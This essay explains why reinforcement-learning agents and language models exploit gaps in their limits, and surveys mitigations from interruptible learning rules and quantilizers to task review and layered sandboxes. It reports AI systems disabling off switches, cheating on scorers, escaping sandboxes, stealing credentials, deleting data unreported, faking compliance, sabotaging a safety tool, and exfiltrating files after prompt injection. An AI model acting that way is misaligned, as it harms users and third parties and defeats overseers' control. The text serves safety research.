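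Thorstad also objects to treating every shuffle as equally likely. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would describe someone who prefers to rob her, but it doesn't show that Thorstad was ever close to having that preference. Turner and colleagues partly agree. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but they think it may be hard to find one that doesn't favour harmful power-seeking.

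The theorem is therefore weak evidence about any particular agent. It gives a reason to check whether a limit reduces the agent's options, but the check has to use the actual reward. In the off-switch corridor from the first section, for example, pressing the button raised the average score from −30 to 36. Comparing those scores is enough to show that the agent gained from the gap, without counting possible goals.

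### Finding the gap

A gap that would increase the agent's reward does no harm if the agent never finds it. Suppose the robot can choose from five actions at each step, and getting past the scanner takes a particular sequence of ten actions. A robot acting at random would produce that sequence in about one attempt in 10 million.

When rewards are this hard to find, designers often add a *novelty bonus*, which rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states. A simple version is β ÷ √N, where N is the number of times the agent has visited the state. With β at 1, the bonus is 1 point on the first visit, 0.1 on the hundredth and 0.01 on the ten-thousandth. In a large environment the agent rarely sees the same state twice, so designers can instead train a second network to predict something about each state, and give a larger bonus where the prediction is poor.

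A novelty bonus comes close to rewarding an agent for testing its limits. A working limit keeps the agent out of certain states, so the bonus for those states stays at its maximum while the bonus elsewhere fades. If the robot has visited an aisle 10,000 times and has never entered the yard next door, its first trip through an open gate earns 100 times the bonus of another trip down the aisle. The bonus for the yard also fades as the robot keeps going there. So a novelty bonus can explain how an agent finds a gap, but the agent will keep using the gap only if doing so also helps with the task.

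Limits can also hide their own gaps. If a shield blocks every route to a high-reward action, the agent never learns that the action is rewarded. The designer doesn't learn this either, because a policy that has never encountered a gap behaves the same as one that would not exploit it. The difference may suddenly appear when the shield changes or the agent moves to a new environment.

Language models have made this premise much easier to satisfy. They learn about Docker and package managers in training, before their first attempt, and o1-preview found an open management interface within a single run. A model that picks the right next step half the time would complete a ten-step route in about one run in 1,000, so a company running 20,000 agents at once should expect about 20 to succeed. If the agents share a message board, a single successful agent could post the route for the rest.

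### Learning rules that ignore overrides

An agent can find a way around its supervisor that brings more reward and still not learn to use it, because some learning rules don't reinforce getting around a supervisor. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong began this line of work with *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). They studied interruptions that temporarily replace the agent's policy with another one, such as a supervisor holding a robot still, and looked for algorithms that learn neither to avoid interruptions nor to seek them. They showed that Q-learning, a standard algorithm, has this property, and that another algorithm, Sarsa, lacks it in its ordinary form but can be modified to have it.

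Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the question to overrides of every kind, including shields. Their *modified-action Markov decision process* is an ordinary MDP with one extra function:

P(a | π, s)

This is the probability that the agent ends up carrying out action a in state s when its policy is π. Without overrides, it is the probability that the policy chooses a in s. With a shield, it is zero for every blocked action. It can depend on the entire policy as well as the current choice, so it can also model a supervisor who inspects the robot's neural network before letting it move.

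An agent can avoid overrides by steering towards situations where they have less effect, for instance by hiding from the supervisor or disabling the off switch. Langlois and Everitt call a tendency to learn this an *adversarial state incentive*. An agent can also choose actions, or a whole policy, that won't trigger an override, for instance by appearing harmless to an inspector. Langlois and Everitt call a tendency to learn this an *adversarial policy incentive*.

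Q-learning has neither. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the most the agent could go on to earn after taking action a in state s. After each step, it moves the estimate towards

r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the next state and a′ is any action available there. The maximum includes actions that the supervisor would override, so the estimates converge to what the agent could earn if nobody interfered.

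In the off-switch corridor, the direct route earns 40 points if nobody interrupts the robot, and pressing the button first earns 36. When the supervisor holds the robot still, Q-learning records that the robot waited, so it updates its estimate for waiting but not for moving forward. Its estimate for the direct route is therefore 40, higher than the 36 for the detour, and the robot leaves the button alone. So Q-learning no longer maximises return once somebody is overriding its actions.

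Sarsa replaces the maximum with the estimate for one next action, and the designer can choose that action in two ways. *Empirical Sarsa* uses the action the robot carried out. When the robot freezes, that action is waiting, and the loss from being stuck spreads back to the steps that led there. Empirical Sarsa therefore values the direct route at about −30 and learns to press the button. *Virtual Sarsa* uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy, even if the supervisor overrides it, so it ignores overrides as Q-learning does.

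*Evolution strategies* create many slightly different policies, run each one, and move towards those with the highest total reward. They don't evaluate single steps, so anything that raised the total gets credit, and the method has both adversarial incentives. Empirical Sarsa has only the incentive to change the situation, because it accounts for overrides at later steps but not at the current step.

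Leike and colleagues suggested that whether an algorithm ignores overrides depends on whether it learns about the policy it is following or about another one. Virtual Sarsa learns about its own policy and still ignores overrides, which rules that explanation out. The behaviour depends instead on the quantity the algorithm converges to.

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge to the best policy for a world without overrides, provided the agent carries out every action in every state infinitely often. Overrides can make that impossible. If a shield always blocks an action, the estimated value of that action never changes. The proofs also require the algorithm to store each estimate separately in a table, whereas modern agents use neural networks. Empirical Sarsa converges only if its equations have a solution, and sometimes they have none.

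The experiments used simplified versions of two gridworlds from Leike and colleagues. One was the off-switch world. In the other, a bottle of whisky stands on the way to the goal. Drinking it earns the agent a small reward, but random actions then often replace the ones the agent chose, making the goal harder to reach. The table shows what the trained policies were most likely to do at the first opportunity.

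| Algorithm | Disabled the off switch? | Drank the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

These are tendencies over 15 training runs, and in the off-switch world individual runs of virtual Sarsa alternated between behaviours. Still, no algorithm behaved as a designer would want in both worlds, because those that left the off switch alone also failed to avoid the whisky. A supervisor's intervention and drunkenness both make the executed action differ from the chosen one, and each algorithm either accounts for such differences or ignores them. A robot that learned to ignore its supervisor's interventions in this way would also not try to avoid damaging its own motors.

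A designer can avoid the dilemma by recording the two cases differently. If Q-learning records the action the agent chose before the whisky altered it, the agent treats stumbling as part of how the world responds to that choice and learns to avoid the bottle. But the designer has to decide in advance, for each kind of override, whether the agent should take account of it. The method also works only for overrides that depend on the agent's current choice, so it can't cover an inspector who examines the whole policy. In a further experiment, a supervisor tested policies in simulation, and again some algorithms ignored oversight while others adapted to it.

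These results contradict the common assumption that reinforcement learning always produces reward-maximising behaviour. They are less reassuring about language models, which developers often train by sampling whole attempts and making the higher-scoring ones more likely. Langlois and Everitt don't analyse that method, but it probably reinforces getting around a block, because it reinforces everything the model wrote in a successful attempt. When a filter rejects a command, the model reads an error message and tries something else, so the filter is part of its environment. This fits OpenAI's records, in which several agents earned reward during training for leaving the boundaries of their tasks.

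### What reward leaves behind in the agent

Even if an agent has found a gap that yields reward, and its learning rule would credit using it, something else in the agent may discourage it from doing so. How likely this is depends partly on how reward affects an agent. Alexander Turner argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that people often misunderstand this. Reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to strengthen whatever computation came before it. An agent that gets reward for putting rubbish in a bin may come to value tidy rooms, full bins, or some mixture of things that has no name. Turner saw little reason to expect it to value reward itself above all else.

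*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a well-known example in which an agent earned reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. It did well in training although it was pursuing neither the coin nor the reward.

If Turner is correct, we can't infer that an agent trained on reward will look for every possible way to get more of it. But this doesn't refute the four-premise argument, because none of its premises are about what the agent wants. The reversing robot, for example, exploits its scanner without valuing anything.

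*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world in a different way. By this definition, the training process is an agent, but the policy it produces usually isn't, because it stays fixed after training. If the manager fits a rear scanner, the robot keeps reversing and stops more often until somebody retrains it. A language model is harder to classify because, although its weights are also fixed, it can read that there is a new scanner and change its plan within the run.

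Some language models also appear to be closer to seeking reward than Turner expected. Højmark and colleagues report that partly trained versions of several frontier models reasoned about how they would be graded. In the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a researcher recalls that a common reaction to the reasoning OpenAI's o3 produced late in training was that the model was just seeking reward within the episode. Most of the agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face were also interested in the scorer. None of this proves that the models valued reward for its own sake, since they may have sought it as a means to another goal.

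Thorstad hopes that a good understanding of morality will restrain capable models. He told GPT-4o to suppose that it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked if it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But moral understanding restrains a model only if it affects the model's choices, and the answer to such a question is poor evidence of what the model will do. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in scoring code even though they showed that they knew users didn't want this and disavowed cheating when asked.

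Training can also weaken whatever discourages an agent from cheating. Anthropic's *From shortcuts to sabotage* (November 2025) describes an example, and The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* gives the details. Researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its reward, then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imaginary criminals and fake compliance with safety rules, although nobody had trained or told it to do so. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study itself, it deliberately wrote a weak tool for detecting misalignment. Further training on human feedback made it behave well in conversation, but not when programming.

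The result depended heavily on the instructions about cheating in the training prompts. Strict warnings against cheating made models far more misaligned in other ways, while permission to cheat made them much less misaligned. The proposed explanation is that a model with permission has no reason to associate cheating with deception and sabotage. A model that earns reward by cheating despite a warning is also being rewarded for disobedience.

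So the same kind of reward can produce very different dispositions, and exploiting one gap may make a model more likely to exploit others. It is less clear how often this happens without hints, because the researchers supplied them.

### Cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8%

Models facing the same gaps exploit them at different rates, which suggests that seeking reward isn't enough to produce exploitation. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. The table combines figures from the tracker with others from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

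| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios in 11 environments, in which each model attempts every variant five times. A run counts as cheating if the agent tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it shouldn't. In one scenario, the agent has to free up space in a shared store of software files. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

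Chance can't explain the range of scores. Even if all the repeats of a scenario came out the same way, leaving only 25 independent trials, the standard error on Gemini 3.8 Flash's score would be about 10 percentage points, while the gap between it and GPT-6.2 Astra is 62 points. Chance could easily explain the difference between 0.8% and 1.1%, though.

Training is an obvious explanation, since every model faced the same scenarios with the same opportunities. But the models also differ in ability, which can raise or lower the rate of cheating. A weak model may fail to notice a gap, but it may also have more reason to cheat if it can't finish the task honestly. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that some models can't get far enough into a hard task to game it.

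Some models may also be better at hiding what they do. UK AISI uses a language model to look for cheating in its own tests and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds, because the monitor can miss cases. NIST, the US standards institute, likewise warns that its counts reflect only what its current review tool detects. In IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Mantas Mazeika of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety raises the possibility that a developer could accidentally train a model to cheat where monitors don't look, which would make it appear honest. A model might also behave well because it suspects it is being tested, as some may have done in Siren.

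The ranking also depends partly on the choice of test. CheatBench, which Mazeika's organisation published in October, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the lowest rate, 11%, and put Gemini and Grok at 75% and 78%. That order broadly matches Gray Swan's, though the rates are higher. But the second-lowest model, Muse Spark 1.3, cheated 39% of the time, so any OpenAI model in that ranking cheated at least as often. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 models may have improved a lot, or the two tests may measure different things. For example, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) counts skipped verification steps as shortcuts, but a test of broken boundaries might not count them.

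*Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* tested OpenAI and Anthropic models in four scenarios and found that small variations in the prompt strongly affected the results. Mazeika says that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes curb cheating. A model that cheats in half its runs under one prompt may therefore cheat much less under another, without any change in its training.

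The tracker does show that training on reward doesn't by itself determine how often a model cheats, because such models are now normally built with reinforcement learning and their rates still differ by a factor of almost 80. To show that training causes the differences, researchers have to change the training and keep everything else the same. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports such an experiment. After further training on examples of cheating that did minor harm, a model's rate of successful cheating on tasks with serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. Training only on tasks without oversight raised the rate of cheating from 23% to 50% on tasks where the model had to evade oversight to cheat. The tasks were artificial and similar in structure, which probably made it easier for the cheating to carry over.

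Reward needn't be the cause, since that experiment trained the model on examples to imitate. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, preliminary work at Anthropic by Hu, Wright and colleagues, trained models on documents that discussed whether Claude tends to cheat but never demonstrated cheating. The models then cheated more or less often, depending on what the documents claimed. A model's readiness to use a gap can therefore change before it has earned any reward for using one. Two models that seek reward equally hard may differ in this readiness because they were trained on different documents about models like themselves.

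## Ways of closing gaps and what each leaves open

A designer who catches an agent exploiting a gap usually forbids what it did. Such a *patch* leaves the incentive for the forbidden behaviour in place, so the agent tends to move to the most similar behaviour that the new rule doesn't cover. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, named this the *nearest unblocked strategy*, and the Arbital page of that name sets out the argument.

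### One patch after another

Suppose the warehouse robot has four ways of doing its rounds. Driving forwards and stopping for people earns 5 points an hour. Reversing, so that the scanner faces away from people, earns 10. Driving sideways earns 9, and holding a tall parcel in front of the scanner earns 8.

When the designer bans reversing, the robot drives sideways instead, and when she bans that, it picks up a tall parcel. After these two patches the robot earns 2 points an hour less, and the packers are no safer. They may even be in more danger, because each ban moves the robot to the option with the next-highest reward, which can be more dangerous than the one she banned. The robot behaves as she wanted only after a third ban.

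Fines work no better unless they are large. A fine of 4 points on each unwanted strategy leaves those strategies worth 6, 5 and 4, so the robot goes back to reversing. A better learning algorithm might also find a fifth strategy, worth 12.

Arbital has a longer story about an AI whose goal is human happiness. The AI plans to give people heroin, so its programmers add a 100-point penalty for doing so. It switches to cocaine, then to inventing a drug that isn't on the banned list, then to paying humans to administer heroin, and then to advertising heroin. After one more patch, it goes back to taking out the rubbish for landladies. All seems well until the AI is too capable for anyone to edit and thinks of altering people's brains directly.

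That story is invented, but OpenAI's agents did something similar when they rebuilt their erased message board out of folder names.

The argument applies only when the agent is searching for whatever serves its goal, the domain is too rich for anyone to list every neighbour of the banned strategy, and the designer cannot write down exactly what is valuable. In noughts and crosses, a designer can ban the centre square and check that none of the other eight gives the same advantage. Nobody can check every alternative to a banned drug, or to a blocked way of getting data out of a computer.

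Patching converges when only a few gaps score better than the intended behaviour, somebody notices each one quickly, and each failure is tolerable. Finding a gap takes at least one failure, so patching is a poor plan when the first failure is a break-in at another company. Charles Ofria needed three rounds of patches to stop his digital organisms from replicating faster. Correcting the labels in Road Runner cut deaths twentyfold but didn't end them.

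Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected in the page's comments that "maximise X, except for these bad ways of doing it" looks so hopeless that reasonable people would build something else. Yudkowsky suspected that the alternatives, once worked out in detail, would also search a rich space for a maximum. Christiano was right that better designs exist on paper, but developers still rely heavily on patches.

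Arbital recommends listing what an agent may do instead of what it may not. This blocks unforeseen strategies by default, but it also blocks good ones, and someone still has to write the list.

### Limits learned from people

A designer who can't list the limits may be able to show the agent how a careful person does the job. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) infer limits from the reward that an expert passes up. In their example, two bridges lead to a goal and a lion sits on the shorter one, but the agent's simulator contains no lion. The expert takes the longer bridge even though the shorter one would earn more reward, which implies that something is wrong with the shorter one.

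The method alternates between two steps. It first trains an agent to earn reward while avoiding whatever a classifier currently rates as forbidden. It then compares the agent with the expert and adjusts the classifier to permit what the expert does and forbid what only the agent does. An extra term keeps the forbidden set small.

Anwar and colleagues tried this on a track where each golden tile is worth 3 points and the agent should go round clockwise. An agent without the constraint stepped back and forth on one tile and outscored the expert. With the learned constraint, the agent performed as well as the expert under the true rules, without being told about the trick. In another test, a constraint learned from a simulated four-legged robot also worked for a rolling robot and for a copy of the four-legged robot with two legs disabled. A rival imitation method did equally well on the original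 tasks, but the constraint it learned forbade so much that the new robots scored lower than robots with no constraint.

The mathematics assumes that actions have deterministic results and that every rule is absolute. A harder problem is that the method can't distinguish a shortcut the expert refused from one the expert never thought of. If the robot discovers a fast, safe route that no human driver knows, the classifier will learn to forbid it. The more capable the agent, the more of its good ideas the classifier will forbid. And if the scanner has a blind side in the real warehouse but not in the simulator, the agent never exploits it in training, so the classifier can't learn to forbid it.

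Demonstrations are also hard to get for some tasks. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) have an evaluator judge the agent's own behaviour instead. The evaluator marks a stretch of behaviour as unsafe if anything unsafe happened in it, and the algorithm treats a state as unsafe if it appears more often in unsafe stretches than in safe ones. If the robot passes the loading dock in 60 unsafe stretches and 40 safe ones, the dock counts as unsafe, even if nothing unsafe ever happened there.

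With enough labels, all of them correct, the only errors are overcautious ones, so an agent that stays within the learned limit also stays within the true one. Using shorter stretches reduces false alarms but requires more labels.

In seven of 11 simulated tasks, the agents came within about 80% of the performance of the best agent trained on the true cost function. But the evaluator was a script that used the true cost function, so it missed nothing, and in the tasks with small obstacles it labelled each step. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that human feedback would be noisier.

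One way to save labels is to show the evaluator only behaviour that contains enough unfamiliar states. This worked better than the other ways of choosing what to show, with about the same number of queries. But because the algorithm groups similar states together, an exploit that looks like ordinary work might never reach the evaluator.

People often find it easier to compare two runs than to score one. The Bradley–Terry model, the standard statistical tool for learning from such comparisons, gives each run a cost and assumes that the larger the difference in cost, the more likely people are to prefer the lower-cost run. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, found that this works badly for safety limits because the model learns which runs are worse but not by how much. People will say that a broken leg is worse than a brush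 on the arm whether it is ten times as bad or 2,000 times. Real costs often include rare, very large values, since one collision tends to lead to another, and the model underestimates them, so the agent appears to be within a limit that it is breaking.

The table shows their results on a navigation task where the average cost should not exceed 20.

| Where the cost function came from | Reward | True cost |
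|---|---|---|
| The true cost function | 23.50 | 20.70 |
| Standard comparison model | 24.26 | 26.97 |
| Chirra and colleagues' method | 5.78 | 8.20 |
| Li and colleagues' method | 23.41 | 18.50 |

Li and colleagues train the cost model to score unsafe runs above a margin instead of merely above zero, and adjust the margin until the model predicts the right proportion of unsafe runs. Their agents stayed within the limit on all six robot tasks, while agents trained with the standard model exceeded it on five.

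Chirra and colleagues' method earned about a quarter of the available reward here, but nearly all of it in their version of this kind of task, where the evaluator labelled every step and the limit was twice as loose. Li and colleagues attribute the lower reward to overestimated costs, which they say come from labelling longer stretches. The method they propose assumes error-free feedback, but people make mistakes.

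With learning from feedback, designers don't have to foresee every exploit when they write the cost formula, but the evaluator has to recognise exploits when they occur. For example, a reviewer who doesn't know that a folder name can carry a message will mark a run as safe even if the agent sent a message that way.

### The written reward as evidence

The designer has already supplied one piece of evidence about what she wants, namely the reward she wrote. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, have the agent treat it as evidence and not as the goal itself. They assume that the designer tried out her reward in some test environments and settled on one that gave good behaviour there. In symbols,

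P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V is how much true reward an agent would earn in the test environments by following the written reward, and β is how reliable the designer is. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each possible true reward.

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a designer who tests an agent on maps with grass and dirt paths. The agent later meets a map with lava, which her reward doesn't cover. An agent that takes the reward literally treats lava as worth zero and walks across it whenever that is quicker. But the designer would have written the same reward whatever she thought of lava, because it never appeared in the tests, so the agent should treat the value of lava as unknown.

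An agent that is unsure whether lava is harmful may still cross it. Suppose reaching the target is worth 20 points and each move loses 1. The safe route takes ten moves and earns 10. The short route takes six moves, two of them onto lava, and earns 14 plus twice the value of a lava square. If the agent thinks that value is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10, the short route averages 14, so an agent that maximises the average will take it, even though it could earn −6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the agent plan for the bad cases. In small simulated maps, this led it to avoid lava that agents crossed when they took the reward function literally.

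This method works well for gaps that appear because the world contains something new. Nobody has to name the new thing, but the agent must be able to perceive that it is new, and it will avoid a harmless blue carpet as readily as lava. The method helps little when the gap was already there during testing. If the robot reversed past the scanner during a test and the designer didn't notice, the method treats her choice of reward as evidence that she doesn't mind.

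### Settling for less than the maximum

*Quantilizers* (Taylor, 2016) leaves the objective unchanged and limits how hard the agent optimises it. The designer starts with a *base distribution* of plans she considers reasonably safe, such as the plans human drivers use. A *quantilizer* ranks these plans by expected reward, keeps the top-ranked plans that together make up a fraction q of the probability, and picks one of those at random. With q at 10%, it picks from the best tenth of what drivers do.

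The attraction is a guarantee about harms nobody has described. Write b(a) for the probability of plan a under the base distribution, and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. Plans outside the top fraction have a Q(a) of zero. Plans inside it become more likely by a factor of 1/q, because the kept probabilities have to add up to one again. So for every plan,

Q(a) ≤ b(a) ÷ q

Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative, including one that the designer has never thought of. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all plans gives

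expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (expected cost under the base distribution) ÷ q

If drivers' plans cause an average of 0.001 injuries per shift, a quantilizer with q at 10% causes an average of at most 0.01. Taylor also showed that if the designer knows only an upper limit on the average cost under the base distribution, no other rule earns more expected reward with the same protection.

For the robot with strategies worth 10, 9, 8 and 5, suppose that of every 1,000 plans drivers use, one exploits the scanner for 10 points, 600 do the job properly for 5, and the rest earn less. An ordinary maximiser always picks the exploit because it scores highest.

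| Fraction kept | Plans in the top group | Chance of the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 exploit, 99 proper | 1% |
| 1% | 1 exploit, 9 proper | 10% |
| 0.1% | 1 exploit | 100% |

The quantilizer does not identify which plan is the exploit, and is safer only because the exploit is rare among drivers. This safety greatly lowers the score, since at 10% the robot gets about 5.05 points an hour, hardly more than a conscientious driver.

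A 1% risk also adds up over many shifts. The designer has to apply the method to whole plans, because if the robot quantilizes each of ten steps separately at 10%, the factor in the bound grows to ten billion and the bound no longer guarantees anything.

Developers often sample several answers from a language model and keep the one with the highest score, a method that has a similar guarantee. With 16 samples, the expected harm is at most 16 times that of a single answer, because the chosen answer can't do more harm than all 16 combined.

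Unlike the learned limits, the bound holds however good the agent becomes at ranking plans, but it depends entirely on the base distribution. If the base is itself a trained model, someone has to know how often it does rare and terrible things, which is hard to measure. The more capable the agent, the more its owner also loses commercially by confining it to the best tenth of ordinary behaviour, and the stronger the temptation to lower q. Taylor's theorems don't cover whether a developer would accept that loss.

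### Repairing a shield's assumptions

A shield's guarantee holds only while the environment behaves as the shield's model assumes. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* describes a shield that detects violations of these assumptions and rebuilds itself. One component compares events with the assumptions and pauses the agent when one is violated. A learning program then loosens the broken assumption just enough to fit what happened, and a second program checks whether a shield can still enforce all the rules under the looser assumption. If no shield can, the learning program loosens the rules as well.

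In one test, a mine pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, because running it then could cause an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. When both occur, the two rules contradict each other and no action is safe. The repaired specification requires the pump to run at high water only if there is no methane.

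| Shield or controller | Kept the rules in training | Kept the rules in deployment | Reward in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shield | 100% | 0% | −747 |
| Repairing shield | 100% | 100% | −765 |
| Fixed controller built from the repaired rules, no learning | 100% | 100% | −1,018 |

Two algorithms that use cost limits also followed the rules in training but almost never in deployment. In a second test, on the submarine game Seaquest, oxygen was changed to run out twice as fast below a certain level. The fixed shield failed in every episode. The repairing shield always kept the submarine from running out of oxygen. Its reward was 59, compared with 76 for a shield that had the right oxygen model from the start.

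These scores are based on the *repaired* rules, so a shield that drops part of a rule during the repair can still get 100%. Dropping part of a rule seems right in the mine, because an explosion is worse than a flood, but the software made that choice without anyone's approval. After each repair, the new rules provably permit everything the old ones did, so a series of repairs can only make the rules looser. The changes are readable, though, so a designer could insist on approving them.

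The repair also comes only after the first violation, and only if the shield can detect that violation. If the shield has no variable for people, the packer whose bench isn't on the map will still get hit. A capable agent could in principle exploit the repairs by causing whatever event makes the software relax an inconvenient rule, though the agents in these tests showed no sign of doing so.

### Tasks that stop paying for exploits

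For language models, the largest source of exploits may be the tasks developers train them on. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 real training environments where they knew cheating earned reward, then put it into simulated versions of that summer's incidents. The model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside companies to get an answer key, in one case after describing the target as real. Without this training, the same model never made an unauthorised attack.

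OpenAI's reconstruction of its own incident did not include this kind of comparison. A before-and-after test can't fully separate the effect of faulty tasks from the effect of more training, but Anthropic also ran several of its released models through the simulations, and none behaved as badly. The trained model seemed to behave well wherever there was no obvious grader, so ordinary alignment tests would probably have missed the problem.

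The remedy is to find and fix faulty tasks. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had started addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was adding many disclaimers to collect a reward meant for honesty. In April, the company froze all changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as exploitable rewards and broken tasks, and reinstated each one only after it was fixed.

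The fixes missed some flawed environments. Anthropic says human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and other flawed environments escaped detection. It suspects these flaws contributed to the incidents it later disclosed. If 10% of a developer's 10,000 environments are faulty, a review that catches 95% of the faulty ones still leaves 50. Those 50 would be mixed in with thousands of sound tasks, unlike the 80 in the experiment, but nobody has published how many faulty environments it takes to affect a model. Qi and colleagues expect reviewing to get harder as models get smarter, because a smarter model can cheat on a task that a weaker one had to do honestly.

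Anthropic now asks the companies that test its models to confirm that every exercise has a solution. But real work includes jobs that can't be done, so a developer also needs to train the model on some deliberately impossible tasks and reward it for reporting that it is stuck. Anthropic left such tasks out when it trained Mythos 5.

### Boundaries that fail separately

The laboratories also changed the safeguards around the agent. Anthropic admitted that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment, and one misunderstanding about internet access was enough to make that layer fail. In its first account of the incidents, Anthropic named further layers that might have helped, such as checking every route to the internet before the exercise.

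Suppose each of two boundaries has a 1% chance of being misconfigured. If the failures are independent, both fail in one case out of 10,000. Suppose there is also a 0.5% chance of a mistake that disables both, such as a shared password or a wrong belief about who was supposed to close the connection. The chance that both fail is then about 0.51%, roughly 50 times higher. A second boundary adds less protection the more it depends on the same people, passwords and software as the first.

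Anthropic's new rules for testers follow this logic. The sandbox should have no internet access by default and connect only to the model, and someone should verify this before every evaluation. The prompt should state the limit as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") rather than as a claim about the network, which the model may find is false. In Siren, adding written rules of this kind cut excursions by at least two thirds. Anthropic also set its own computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default and retired some shared internal services, the kind of component through which OpenAI's agents had found each other. The plan in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also includes network and access protections, confined execution and "defense in depth".

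Before an evaluation, testers should also have the model look for a way out of the sandbox, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. This is one of the few practical ways to find gaps that nobody has thought of, but it takes many attempts. If the model finds a way out in one run in 5,000, there is a 2% chance that it will do so in 100 trial runs, but a 98% chance that it will do so at least once in an evaluation of 20,000 runs.

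Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a network filter that worked as designed and still let data out. Claude Cowork, an assistant for office work, ran in a virtual machine that could contact only approved addresses, including Anthropic's own. Somebody reported that a malicious file could carry an attacker's access key and hidden instructions that would lead Claude to upload the user's files to the attacker's account at Anthropic. The filter allowed the upload because the address was approved. The engineers concluded that approving an address grants access to every function available there, and they now reject any request that doesn't carry the virtual machine's own key. Claude was following an attacker's instructions in this case, not seeking reward, but an agent looking for a way out of its sandbox could use the same route. The case also shows the weakness in Arbital's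 advice to list what is allowed.

The standard components in Anthropic's products held up, and the failures came from parts its engineers had built themselves, so the company recommends building boundaries from old software that has already been heavily attacked wherever possible. It also puts two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms outside the virtual machine, where they would keep working even if an agent took full control of it. These boundaries work regardless of how a prompt has changed the model's behavior. In an internal exercise, an employee unknowingly gave Claude a harmful prompt that looked like routine instructions, and Claude sent out secret credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. Blocking outgoing traffic would have stopped it every time.

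Isolation has its own drawbacks. Early versions of Anthropic's Cowork became unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start, and customers' security software couldn't inspect what happened inside it. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers off their normal work to harden its systems. But a sandbox around its coding tool cut requests for the user's permission by 84%, because an agent that can do less damage needs less supervision.

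Layers are least reliable against an agent that is searching for a way through. Multiplying together each layer's small probability of failure works for mistakes people make by chance, whereas the agents at OpenAI worked on one barrier until they got past it and then started on the next. Every extra layer still slows the agent down and gives it another chance to fail, but a group of agents that share their discoveries has to get past each layer only once.

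### What each method asks of the designer

The table compares the methods on three points. Its last column is mostly inference, because the experiments on learned limits and shield repair used agents far weaker than those that attacked Hugging Face.

| Method | Must someone know the gap in advance? | Cost in performance | With a more capable agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | Yes, each one | Low | Gets worse, as new strategies appear |
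| Limits learned from people | No, but someone must recognise the harm or avoid it | From almost none to about three quarters of the reward | Gets worse when the agent outruns its teachers |
| Inverse reward design | No, but the agent must notice what is new | Avoids harmless novelties too | Unclear |
| Quantilizers | No, but the base must be safe | High, and it grows with ability | The bound holds |
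| Shield repair | No, but the shield must be able to perceive the violation | Small in two tests | Gets worse if the agent can trigger repairs |
| Repairing tasks | Yes, or a review must find it | Mostly staff time | Gets harder, as more tasks become exploitable |
| Independent boundaries | No | Staff time and convenience | Holds until the agent can break each layer |

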